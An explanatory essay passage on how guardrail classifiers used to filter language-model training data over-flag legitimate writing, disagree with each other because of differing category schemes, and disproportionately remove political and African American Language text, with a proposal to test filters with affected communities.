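A classifier that considers a whole passage should make fewer of the mistakes that come from judging single words, and Beam's classifier did much better than older ones on difficult pages. But the three guardrail models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* are also language models, and the audit's two reviewers would have kept most of the sentences those models flagged. One, from writing about music, described how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang about sexual pleasure.

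The guardrails also often disagreed with each other. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The researchers trace this to the categories each developer chose. Llama Guard's 14 categories come from Meta's rules for using its models, while MD-Judge has 66 categories from a research project. Two guardrails can therefore label the same sentence differently even if each applies its own definition correctly.

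A filter that is better at reading text can also remove more of it. Of the sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, the guardrails labeled about 1.5% to 4.2% unsafe. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's labels in this set were for politically sensitive topics. A developer who used it to clean a corpus would lose political writing that a list of sexual words would not have removed. Schools that blocked a whole "sexuality" category also lost material that a narrower filter would have let through.

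Even with a more accurate classifier, developers therefore still have to decide what to remove. In his dissent, Stevens argued that libraries should make such decisions locally, because they know their own communities. Developers of a model used all over the world have no single community to consult. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* suggests asking members of affected groups how a corpus represents them and then testing filters on that material. This would have caught some of the mistakes with African American Language, but it won't always produce a clear answer, since the native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study disagreed about which texts reinforced stereotypes.
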